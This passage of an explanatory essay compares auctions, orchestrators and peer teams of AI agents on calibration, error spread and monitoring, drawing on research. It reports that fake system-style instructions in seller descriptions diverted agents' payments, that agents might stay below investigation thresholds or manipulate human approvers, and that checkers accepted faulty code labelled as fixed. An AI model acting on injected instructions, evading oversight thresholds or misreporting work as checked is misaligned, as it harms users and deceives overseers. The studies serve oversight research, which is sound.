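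*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language model agents responded to incentives more consistently than humans did in matching systems, which pair participants according to their stated preferences. It also suggests that markets for agents may need stricter protection against strategic lying. That makes sense, since an agent that reliably follows incentives will probably lie when lying is rewarded.

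### Agents that overrate themselves

An agent can bid honestly and still be wrong. Suppose two agents offer to do a task that is worth 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The auctioneer multiplies each agent's chance of success by 20, subtracts that agent's cost and picks the agent with the higher result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 5 |
| Claimed chance of success | 95% | 85% |
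| Actual chance of success | 60% | 85% |
| Expected value according to the claim | 15 | 12 |
| Actual expected value | 8 | 12 |

The claims favor A, so the auctioneer loses an average of 4 on such tasks. The second-price rule doesn't help if A sincerely believes its claim, because the rule removes the motive to lie but doesn't correct mistakes.

Real models make mistakes of this size. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) compared six models' estimates of their chances of success on 93 programming tasks with their results. All six succeeded on 75% to 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Their estimates of token use were worse. Gemini 3 Pro estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

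Fradkin and Krishnan also turned each model's estimates into bids and simulated auctions in which the model won if its bid was below a random price limit between $0 and $1. Three of the models had exactly the same success rate, but won very different amounts of work:

| Model | Average claimed success | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
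| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |

Most of the difference comes from a $2 penalty for failure, which each bid had to cover. Leaving token costs aside, a model with success rate *p* breaks even at a bid of 2(1 − *p*)/*p*. At the average success rate Gemini claimed, that is about 15 cents. At GPT-5.2's, it is $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. With accurate estimates, both would have needed to bid about 48 cents. So the auction favored models that claimed high success rates, and equally good models with lower estimates got almost no work. These are older models, and newer ones may estimate their own success rates more accurately.

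### Track records, deposits and payment on results

The simplest remedy is to rely on an agent's track record instead of its claimed chance of success. If A has succeeded on 60 of its last 100 tasks, the auctioneer can replace the claimed 95% with 60% and choose B. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) applies this principle by allocating reasoning steps according to a corrected estimate of each model's competence instead of its raw confidence. Alternatively, the platform can make its own estimates instead of asking the agents. In *IEMAS* (2026), it maintains a predictive model of the agents and consults it before each auction.

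Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a card that summarized its past success rate and how far it had overestimated or underestimated itself. The typical gap between claimed and actual success fell from about 11 percentage points to 6. But average profits in the simulated auctions hardly changed, because a model's average success rate doesn't reveal which particular tasks it will fail.

Records also go out of date. A developer can update a model, and the new version keeps the reputation the old one earned. In *Economy of Minds*, a 2026 system in which agents bid for the right to act, unsuccessful agents go bankrupt and successful ones mutate, so the agent that earned a good record may differ from the one now bidding. An owner can also abandon a bad record by registering the same agent under a new name.

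Payment on verified results makes overconfidence expensive. If an agent with cost *c* and success rate *p* receives nothing when it fails, it needs a fee of at least *c*/*p* to break even. A deposit of *D*, which the agent forfeits if it fails, raises this to (*c* + *D*(1 − *p*))/*p*. For the two agents above, the fees are:

| | A, believing its 95% claim | A, knowing its true 60% | B |
|---|---|---|---|
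| Payment on results | 4.21 | 6.67 | 5.88 |
| Payment on results and a deposit of 5 | 4.47 | 10.00 | 6.76 |

If A's estimate of its success rate is accurate, it asks for more than B and loses the auction, as it should. If its inflated claim is an honest mistake, it still wins the auction but loses money. Without a deposit, it receives 5.88 on 60% of tasks, an average of 3.53 per task, and spends 4 on every task, so it loses 0.47 per task. With the deposit, it loses 1.94 per task. These losses give its owner a good reason to correct the estimate.

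A deposit also deters low bids from agents that are unlikely to succeed. Without a deposit, an agent with a cost of 1 and a 20% chance of success needs a fee of only 5, so it would beat B even though its work is worth much less to the buyer. With a deposit of 5, it needs a fee of 25. But deposits also deter good agents that underestimate their chance of success, much as the $2 penalty in *MarketBench* priced GPT-5.2 out. Deposits work best when agents have different owners, because if one company owns them all, a forfeited deposit only moves money between its own accounts.

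All these remedies need somebody to check the work. Automatic tests make that easy for a programming task. For the merger report, the company might not find out what the rival was worth until long after buying it. If the auctioneer accepts the debt figure of $105 million, the accounts agent gets its fee, recovers its deposit and improves its record.

### What the auction record contains and omits

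An auction leaves an overseer with a named contractor, a price and a promised result for each task. An orchestrator's instructions to its subagents often contain the same information, but an auction can't run without it. Each item is useful, and each leaves something out:

| In the record | What an overseer can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Named contractor | Question, suspend or charge the agent responsible | Whether a subcontractor did the work |
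| Price | Compare bids and question one that looks too low | Costs that fall on other people |
| Promised result | Check whether the contractor delivered | How the contractor did the work |

Subcontracting can hide which agent made a mistake. An earlier system had kept a central register of contracts, but Smith decided against one because it would have required more messages. Without one, if the accounts agent hired another agent to read the charts, the buyer's record would name only the accounts agent. That may be enough to decide who should pay for the error, but it does not identify the faulty agent, which other contractors may go on hiring.

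Harm to third parties is a more serious omission because the auction may favor harmful methods. Suppose one agent plans to find the debt figure by breaking into the rival's servers. If this takes less work than reading the accounts, the agent can submit the lowest bid and win, because the price doesn't include the damage to the rival. A contract can forbid such methods, but the auctioneer would have to inspect the work to know whether the contractor obeyed.

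Overseers check the work in an auction by reading the agents' traces, as in any other structure. A company that hosts other people's agents may be able to read these traces even though it can't change the agents. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested one use of this access on small reasoning models that bid in auctions. A program extracted the numbers from each model's written reasoning and flagged any bid that disagreed with them. With reasoning limited to 768 tokens, the models on their own closed 42% to 85% of the gap between their bidding and a calculator's. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's raised this to between 84% and 100%. The method needs a task simple enough for a calculator to solve, so it wouldn't work for reading a merger target's accounts.

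### A proposal for supervised agent markets

The most detailed plan for filling these gaps comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire one another. No single agent would have general abilities, so testing agents one at a time could miss the danger. They propose that such agents trade inside a controlled market, with gates on everything that enters or leaves. Its main rules cover identity, auditing and reputation:

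- **Identity:** Every agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The rule extends to agents that other agents create.
- **Auditing:** Agents' transactions and decisions go into a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes, so that an overseer can trace a harmful outcome back to the decision that caused it.
- **Reputation:** Agents need a good record to gain access. One that breaches trust can quickly lose its credentials and its deposit, and overseers review its entire history.

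Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also have to put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Software would release payment only when the result met the terms of the contract, and an AI judge would assess work too complex for a simple test. Agents would pay for some of the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The plan also includes automatic trading halts, which are discussed under shutdown.

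The rules address the omissions in an ordinary auction record quite well. The identity rule would reveal hidden subcontractors, the ledger would show more of how agents did the work, and the fees would put a price on harm to others. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a market may be easier to govern than one very capable model, because overseers can regulate dealings between agents from the outside, whereas a model's internal reasoning is hard to inspect.

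That argument is only partly convincing. Each agent in the market is a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, and the ledger can record only what reaches it. Cryptography can prove that nobody altered an entry, but not that the entry was true to begin with, so the ledger would preserve the accounts agent's wrong debt figure.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. A market is economically useful only if it affects the outside world, but dangerous abilities could escape through any channel that connects them. The people who approve important actions may receive more requests than they can read, or agents may manipulate them. Agents may also learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger an investigation, so the proposal recommends keeping the thresholds secret and changing them.

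Competition may also put careful agents at a disadvantage. In the earlier auction with costs of 4, 6 and 9, suppose the cheapest agent adds safety checks that cost 3. Its cost rises to 7, and the job goes to the agent at 6, which runs no checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. A simpler solution is to accept bids only from agents that run the checks, which the eligibility rules in Smith's announcements allow. Every bidder then bears the cost.

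The hardest objection to the plan is that it gives a decentralized market a powerful center. Somebody has to maintain the directory of identities, keep the ledger and choose the AI judges. A company, a government or the agents themselves could take over these functions and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. The plan also assumes that its layers of defense would fail for different reasons, which is doubtful if the bidders, judges and overseers all run on the same model.

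Tomašev and colleagues say that many of these measures still need development. There may be little time for this, because Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) observe in *When Agent Markets Arrive* that companies are already building agent markets piecemeal and that early design choices tend to become permanent. Identity rules in particular would be hard to add once millions of anonymous agents were trading.

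### What happened in simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built by Microsoft researchers in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives proposals and pays for one. This isn't an auction in the strict sense, because the agent chooses freely among the offers. The researchers ran the market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, using invented data about Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

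Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth *V*, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items, so the customer gained *V* minus the price. Any other purchase was worth nothing, and the customer lost the full price.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain very close to the maximum possible. The gain was lower with ordinary search, and it generally fell further as the list of results grew. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

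Agents favored whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a business gains more by replying faster than by offering a better or cheaper service.

An auction can prevent this by waiting for the deadline and then ranking all the bids with a formula. The original contract net doesn't guarantee that wait, because Smith let a manager save time by awarding a contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrived. An overseer who wants bidders to compete on quality should remove that option.

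Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text that imitated system instructions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would be fooled. But the variation between models matters for oversight, because the operator of an open market doesn't choose which models its customers use.

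A completed sale doesn't mean that both sides did well. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between agents using nine models, and the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also describes Project Deal, in which Anthropic employees' Claude agents traded the employees' belongings. The more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less. An overseer who looked only at the list of sales could not tell that one side had a weaker negotiator.

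### Auctions against central planners

Several 2026 studies directly compare auctions with central control. In the system that Gemp and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, an agent buys an unfinished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next. The highest bid wins because agents are paying for the chance to do the work. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward. Each agent's profit is what it receives minus what it paid for the task and what its work cost.

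Gemp and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers were scattered across separate document collections. The market answered 73% correctly, compared with 48% for a single agent that ran the whole search using the same small model. With a larger model, the single agent reached 79%, but at ten times the market's cost. On difficult mathematics problems, an auction scored 74.8%, against 72.6% for an orchestrator that received written instructions on when to continue. These markets still had a central assessor model, whose scores fed into the agents' bids.

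A smaller experiment also favored the market. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, by one of the two researchers behind *MarketBench*, compared three arrangements on 15 tasks:

| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market with three bidders | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Orchestrator with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second agent could try after the first had failed. It did poorly on programming. Four of the 15 programming runs never found a contractor, whereas an orchestrator would have assigned the work to an agent.

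Fradkin and Krishnan found no clear winner between a central router and a market. On 50 programming tasks, with the same six models available as workers, the router solved 27 and the market solved 23. Giving the bidders their track records raised the market's total to 28. But an earlier run of the market without track records had solved 29, so chance could explain all these differences. In *Economy of Minds*, the auction does seem to improve performance. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market design, such as the auction.

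These studies measure accuracy and cost. None tests whether auctions or hierarchies make it easier to monitor agents, find the cause of a failure, detect collusion or shut a system down. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

In a translation test, they gave each step only one agent that could do it. With no competition, that agent could offer almost nothing for the unfinished task. Agents earlier in the chain couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left even fewer buyers, until the market collapsed. With four competitors at each step, the market worked under every bidding method they tried. An overseer who suspends an untrustworthy agent may remove the last competitor at some step, so a market that relies on suspension for discipline needs spare bidders for every kind of task.

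## In which structure do errors spread least?

Errors spread least when something checks each piece of work before other agents rely on it. An orchestrator is well placed to do this because every result passes through it. In experiments, teams under an orchestrator do better than teams of peers on most measures of how errors spread, though both complete about the same number of tasks. None of the experiments includes an auction.

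### What a hub can catch

Suppose each of the four specialists working on the merger report makes a serious mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others, and one mistake is enough to ruin the report. If nobody checks their work, all four are right 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time, so the report fails about 34% of the time. If an orchestrator corrects three mistakes in four, each specialist's chance of ruining the report falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the report fails 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%, of the time.

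This calculation assumes that the orchestrator makes no mistakes of its own. But if it misunderstands the board's request and asks for a valuation of only the rival's American business, all four specialists do the wrong work, and checking their parts won't help. Let *e* be each worker's error rate, *c* the share of errors the hub catches, *h* the hub's own error rate and *n* the number of workers. The team then fails with probability

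1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

A hub may also miss the same errors as its workers. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this by multiplying the share of errors a checker would otherwise catch by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is how strongly the checker's failures depend on those of the agent it checks. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hub that would otherwise catch 75% of errors catches only 37.5%.

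| Hub | Share of errors caught | Hub's own error rate | Reports that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34% |
| Never errs | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Errs as often as a worker | 75% | 10% | 19% |
| Also shares the workers' blind spots | 37.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Catches one error in four | 25% | 10% | 34% |

A fallible hub can still be very useful, but the hub in the last row achieves almost nothing. Even a hub that catches 75% of errors does more harm than good if it errs more than 27% of the time.

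The calculation supports checking, which doesn't require a hub. Three peers that each caught 37% of a colleague's mistakes would together catch 75% if each missed mistakes independently of the others, which is less likely if they are copies of the same model.

An auction in which nobody inspects the finished work differs from an unchecked team only in that bidding may select better specialists. If bidding halved each specialist's error rate, the report would fail 19% of the time, compared with 34% without bidding and 10% under an infallible hub.

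### What the scaling study measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared team structures in a controlled experiment at Google and MIT, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and a benchmark. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were current in 2025. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web browsing, office work, planning in Minecraft, software repair and command-line tasks. Every structure received the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget.

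Besides a single agent, there were four kinds of team:

- **Independent agents:** Three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Peers:** Three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Orchestrator:** One agent directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator directs subagents that can also send each other some messages.

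The averages across all six benchmarks were:

| | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead (extra turns) | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is their trace-level error amplification, an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time.

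Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio calculated from the average completion rates in the table is 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams.

The 17.2 figure comes from independent agents that never exchanged a message, so it does not describe a peer network. The relevant comparison is 7.8 for peers against 4.4 for a hierarchy. This suggests that a hierarchy wastes less effort on coordination failures, although the peers completed slightly more tasks.

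Trace-level amplification also predicted performance poorly. In a statistical model of all 260 configurations, its direct effect was indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.66), as was its interaction with the number of tools (*p* = 0.33). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (*p* = 0.02), but not after correction for the number of effects tested. The test was weak, however, because Kim and colleagues used a single value of the measure for each structure across all benchmarks. The model could therefore hardly separate the measure's effect from those of other differences between the structures.

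### Which errors an orchestrator reduced

Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors into four types, which gives a clearer picture of what checking achieved:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its own premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numbers that drift more than 5% from the truth | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
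| Leaving out information established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator did better than the peers on every type of error except numerical errors, where they tied. The misread debt figure in the merger report is closest to a numerical error, so this study gives no reason to expect an orchestrator to catch it more often than peers would. Combining the two structures in a hybrid made some problems worse, with numerical errors in 26.4% of cases and coordination failures in 12.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the complexity of the hybrid's rules.

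The three structures in which agents check each other made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. They completed about the same number of tasks, probably because coordination used up much of the fixed computation budget. A team under an orchestrator needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent, which left less computation for each turn.

### Why the task matters more than the structure

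The effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement to a 70.0% decline, relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
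| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operational data. Even without an orchestrator, independent agents improved the results by 57%, so most of the gain came from having several agents, and the orchestrator added less.

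In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, an orchestrator assigned the crafting to one agent. Assigning two others to research the recipe and to check an inventory that everyone could already see added almost nothing but messages.

Peers did better than the orchestrator on four of the six benchmarks. Some of these differences are too small to rely on, especially in software repair and command-line work, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and the margins of error were around 20 percentage points.

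The most reliable result is that once a single agent succeeds on a task more than about 45% of the time, adding agents helps little or makes results worse. Newer models can do more alone, so teams should help less on these benchmarks. Teams can still help on harder problems, as Lattimer and colleagues found in research mathematics.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best structure in 87% of the configurations set aside for testing. It did worse on web browsing with three newer language models, where it predicted the hybrid would win every time. The orchestrator and peer structures tied when the agents ran on GPT-5.2, peers won on Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the orchestrator won on Gemini 3.0 Flash. An overseer therefore can't assume that the ranking of structures will stay the same when the language model changes.

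### When the orchestrator makes the mistake

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in four systems that used GPT-4o as the orchestrator for online research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator if it had planned badly or chosen the wrong agent, and a worker if it had misused a tool. They attributed 67.7% of failures to orchestrators and the rest to workers. In document retrieval, the orchestrator's share reached 79%.

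Without a peer network for comparison, these figures don't show that a hierarchy fails more often. They also partly reflect the orchestrator's success at correcting workers. Zhu and colleagues found that an orchestrator can often notice a worker's error and change the plan to work around it, which removes some workers' failures from the count but gives the orchestrator more to keep track of. Sometimes it then loses its place, repeats steps or stops too early.

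The main experiment tested other models as orchestrators over seven workers on 679 tasks. Zhu and colleagues followed the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to use next, which they measured as entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gives to worker *i*. An orchestrator that is certain has an entropy of 0, and one that thinks four workers equally suitable has an entropy of 2. In their equation, the uncertainty has two changing parts:

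- **Planning:** A wave that dies away as the orchestrator works out what to do, *A*e^(−*γt*) sin(*ωt* + *φ*).
- **Accumulated history:** A term that keeps growing as reports pile up, *β* ln(*t* + 1).

If the second part grows large enough, the orchestrator can no longer identify which worker it needs. Replacing the workers' reports with correct information reduced the size of the wave from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's confusion therefore came from its workers' reports, which makes it harder to say which of them failed. The equation is less convincing because it has six adjustable numbers and the main fits cover only six steps, so it could match many different patterns.

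More reasoning did not prevent these failures. GPT-5 completed 25.1% of steps correctly on its high reasoning setting and 30.2% on its low setting, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues call this the reasoning trap, and suggest that the orchestrator's long reasoning crowds out its instructions and its workers' reports. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long records better.

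Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They built teams from one strong and one weak model and tried each in both roles. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents:

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
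| Google | 18% | 23% |

These differences of two to five points come from one web-browsing benchmark with 100 tasks, so they are only suggestive. But they fit the hub calculation, in which better workers leave the hub fewer mistakes to catch. A company that uses its best model as the hub and cheaper models as workers may be making a mistake, at least for this kind of work.

### Teams with one faulty member

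In an earlier experiment, Huang, Zhou and colleagues sabotaged one agent at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, 2024). The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

| Structure | Systems tested | Fall in performance |
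|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Two debaters with a judge; a four-agent problem-solving team | 5.5% |
| Flat group | Two agents in conversation; one model playing several characters | 10.5% |
| Chain | Two programming teams that pass work down a line | 23.7% |

The result is now used to argue for hierarchies, but it is weak evidence for today's agents. The models are old, and Huang and colleagues give different figures for the hierarchy in their conclusion, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of sabotage. The systems also differed in more than their structure. In the hierarchies, several agents answered the same question and a higher-level agent compared their answers, whereas one of the flat groups had only two members.

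The sabotaged agent in the hierarchies was also a debater or a solver, never the judge. In two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues sabotaged either an agent that gave instructions or one that carried them out. One team's programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. The other team's score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. Errors by the agent giving instructions did more damage in both teams, which is consistent with the hub calculation.

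Huang and colleagues removed most of the harm without changing who reported to whom. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that checked and corrected messages. In one programming chain, this checking mattered far more than having an agent in charge. Sabotaged instructions had cut the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two changes raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

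Checkers are easy to fool, however. In one example, agents rejected a faulty program, then accepted it with the same error once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. Writing "checked against the accounts" beside the wrong debt figure might have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues also found that adding errors sometimes improved the results. An obvious mistake could prompt the other agents to ask for a correction, and the team sometimes found an older mistake nearby while fixing it.

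### Better structure or more information?

A team may do better than a single agent because it is well organized, or because its members have seen more evidence. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that if no new information enters from outside, a network of agents can't make better decisions on average than an ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. This result helps to separate the two explanations.

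The main step of the proof is that a message written from evidence can lose information about the truth but can't add any. If *H* is the original evidence, *M* is the message, and *V* is the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve with the information available, then *V*(*M*) ≥ *V*(*H*). In the merger example, *H* is the chart and *M* is the accounts agent's summary, so ten critics who read only the summary can't do better than an ideal reader of the chart. Ao and colleagues conclude that extra agents help only if they bring in new evidence, preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost, or provide a review that doesn't merely repeat earlier work.

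The result assumes an ideal decision maker that uses all the evidence perfectly. An orchestrator usually reads summaries and may misunderstand them, so the result doesn't prove that orchestrators are better than peers. It also doesn't prove that one real agent always beats a team, because models tend to make more mistakes when they are given more material.

Anchan and Sen built their model around this second problem. Giving each part of a long job to a fresh agent keeps each agent's material short, but every handoff loses some information. Splitting the job helps once it prevents more errors than the handoffs cause. They measured both effects on a task of reconciling a long ledger and predicted that handing over every five steps would start to help once the task reached about ten steps. The team beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points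 of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen didn't test anything shorter than 20 steps, so the ten-step threshold is unconfirmed.

These results complicate experiments that compare structures. If one team makes more searches or keeps longer records, its advantage may come from the extra information rather than its structure. In May, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) wrote in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that they knew of no published study that had fully avoided this problem. Kim and colleagues came fairly close by giving all teams the same tools and computing budget. But in financial analysis, their single agent explored fewer sources than the team did, so part of the team's 80.8% improvement probably came from consulting more sources.

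Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a test with stricter controls on information. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 real-world questions under five different forms of coordination. All five used the same model, tools, prompt template and output limit per call, with web search off, although total computation could vary. No difference between any two forms was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that structure alone may matter less than comparisons with unequal information imply.

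### When peers don't share what they know

Anthropic tested how well groups of agents combine scattered information, using a setup psychologists call a hidden profile. In each trial, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

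A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials, but groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. As in similar experiments with people, the agents tended to base their choice on what they all already knew. Some never mentioned the information only they had, and others dropped their position once the group seemed to agree.

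Suppose only the contracts agent in the merger team knows that the rival will lose its largest customer next year. If the other three agents have seen only healthy accounts and a growing market, the group may recommend buying the rival. The error then spreads by consensus, even though no agent has misread anything.

An orchestrator wouldn't automatically solve this. It could ask each subagent for every fact that might change the decision, before they see each other's views. But if the contracts agent leaves the lost customer out of its summary, the orchestrator is no better informed than the peers. Anthropic didn't test an orchestrator that received only reports, so its experiment shows the harm from scattering information but not how much of it a hierarchy would prevent.

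### What changes when one agent is "CEO"

Anthropic also compared flat and hierarchical instructions directly. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a discussion forum and a code repository. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as programmers, artists and testers. In a third, it named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

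The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games that were hard to understand and didn't run at a speed people could play. The choice of model had a much clearer effect on how the agents worked:

| Models | How the agents handled changes to the code |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Worked on the same files, but abandoned many conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Merged most changes, but mostly by keeping to their own files |
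| Sonnet 5 | Worked on shared files and merged most changes |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but completed few of them.

One explanation is that the CEO couldn't stop errors before they reached the final product, which is how the hub reduces them in the hub calculation. Anthropic describes the CEO version as a change in the prompt and mentions no rule that the CEO had to approve code before it entered the game. If agents could still merge their own work, naming a CEO would add a source of instructions but no check on their code. In the scaling study, by contrast, subagents under an orchestrator could only submit their results through it.

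The experiment can't rule out a benefit from hierarchy, even one that is only declared. All the games were so poor that a modest improvement might not have been visible, and Anthropic reports its merged-code figures as averages over the three prompts. The experiment also didn't measure how far individual errors spread. But an overseer who reads "hierarchical" in a system's description should find out whether the orchestrator can block bad work.

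### When every agent makes the same choice

Even a hub with real authority may not help if it would make the same decisions as its workers. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

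Identical choices can also overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began checking the queue as often as 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted only 117 jobs.

An orchestrator can prevent many of these collisions by giving each agent a different branch name and project and deciding whose job runs next. Peers can do the same if they agree on rules in a shared forum, though Anthropic warns that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

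Neither method deals with a mistake that every copy of a model tends to make, because the orchestrator or the other peers will probably approve it. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. A company that builds its whole team from one model and gives each agent similar instructions loses much of that variety.

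## Which structure is easiest to monitor?

An orchestrator hierarchy is probably the easiest structure to follow, because the orchestrator's trace contains the plan, the assignments and the reports. But the orchestrator can be wrong about what its subagents are doing. To know what the agents actually did, an overseer has to monitor each one's actions, which takes about the same effort in every structure.

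### What there is to read

An orchestrator and its subagents exchange instructions and reports in ordinary language. A monitor that reads them in order can usually tell what the team is trying to do and how far it has got. Auction messages are announcements, bids and awards, mostly in a fixed format. A simple program can check them, for example by flagging a bid far below the others, but they contain little about how the winner does the work. Peers exchange questions, findings and objections in whatever order they come up, so a monitor has to work out who is doing what.

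The amount of reading also differs. A team of 45 agents has 44 links under an orchestrator and 990 if every agent can write to every other. To compare the number of messages, suppose each team completes one round of work:

- **Hierarchy:** The orchestrator gives each subagent a task and gets a report back.
- **Auction:** The auctioneer offers 44 tasks, and all 44 bidders bid on each.
- **Direct messages:** Each peer writes once to every other peer.
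- **Forum:** Each peer posts once where all the others can read it.

| Structure | Links | Messages in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator hierarchy | 44 | 88 |
| Auction | 44 | 3,960 |
| Peers with direct messages | 990 | 1,980 |
| Peers with a forum | 45 | 45 |

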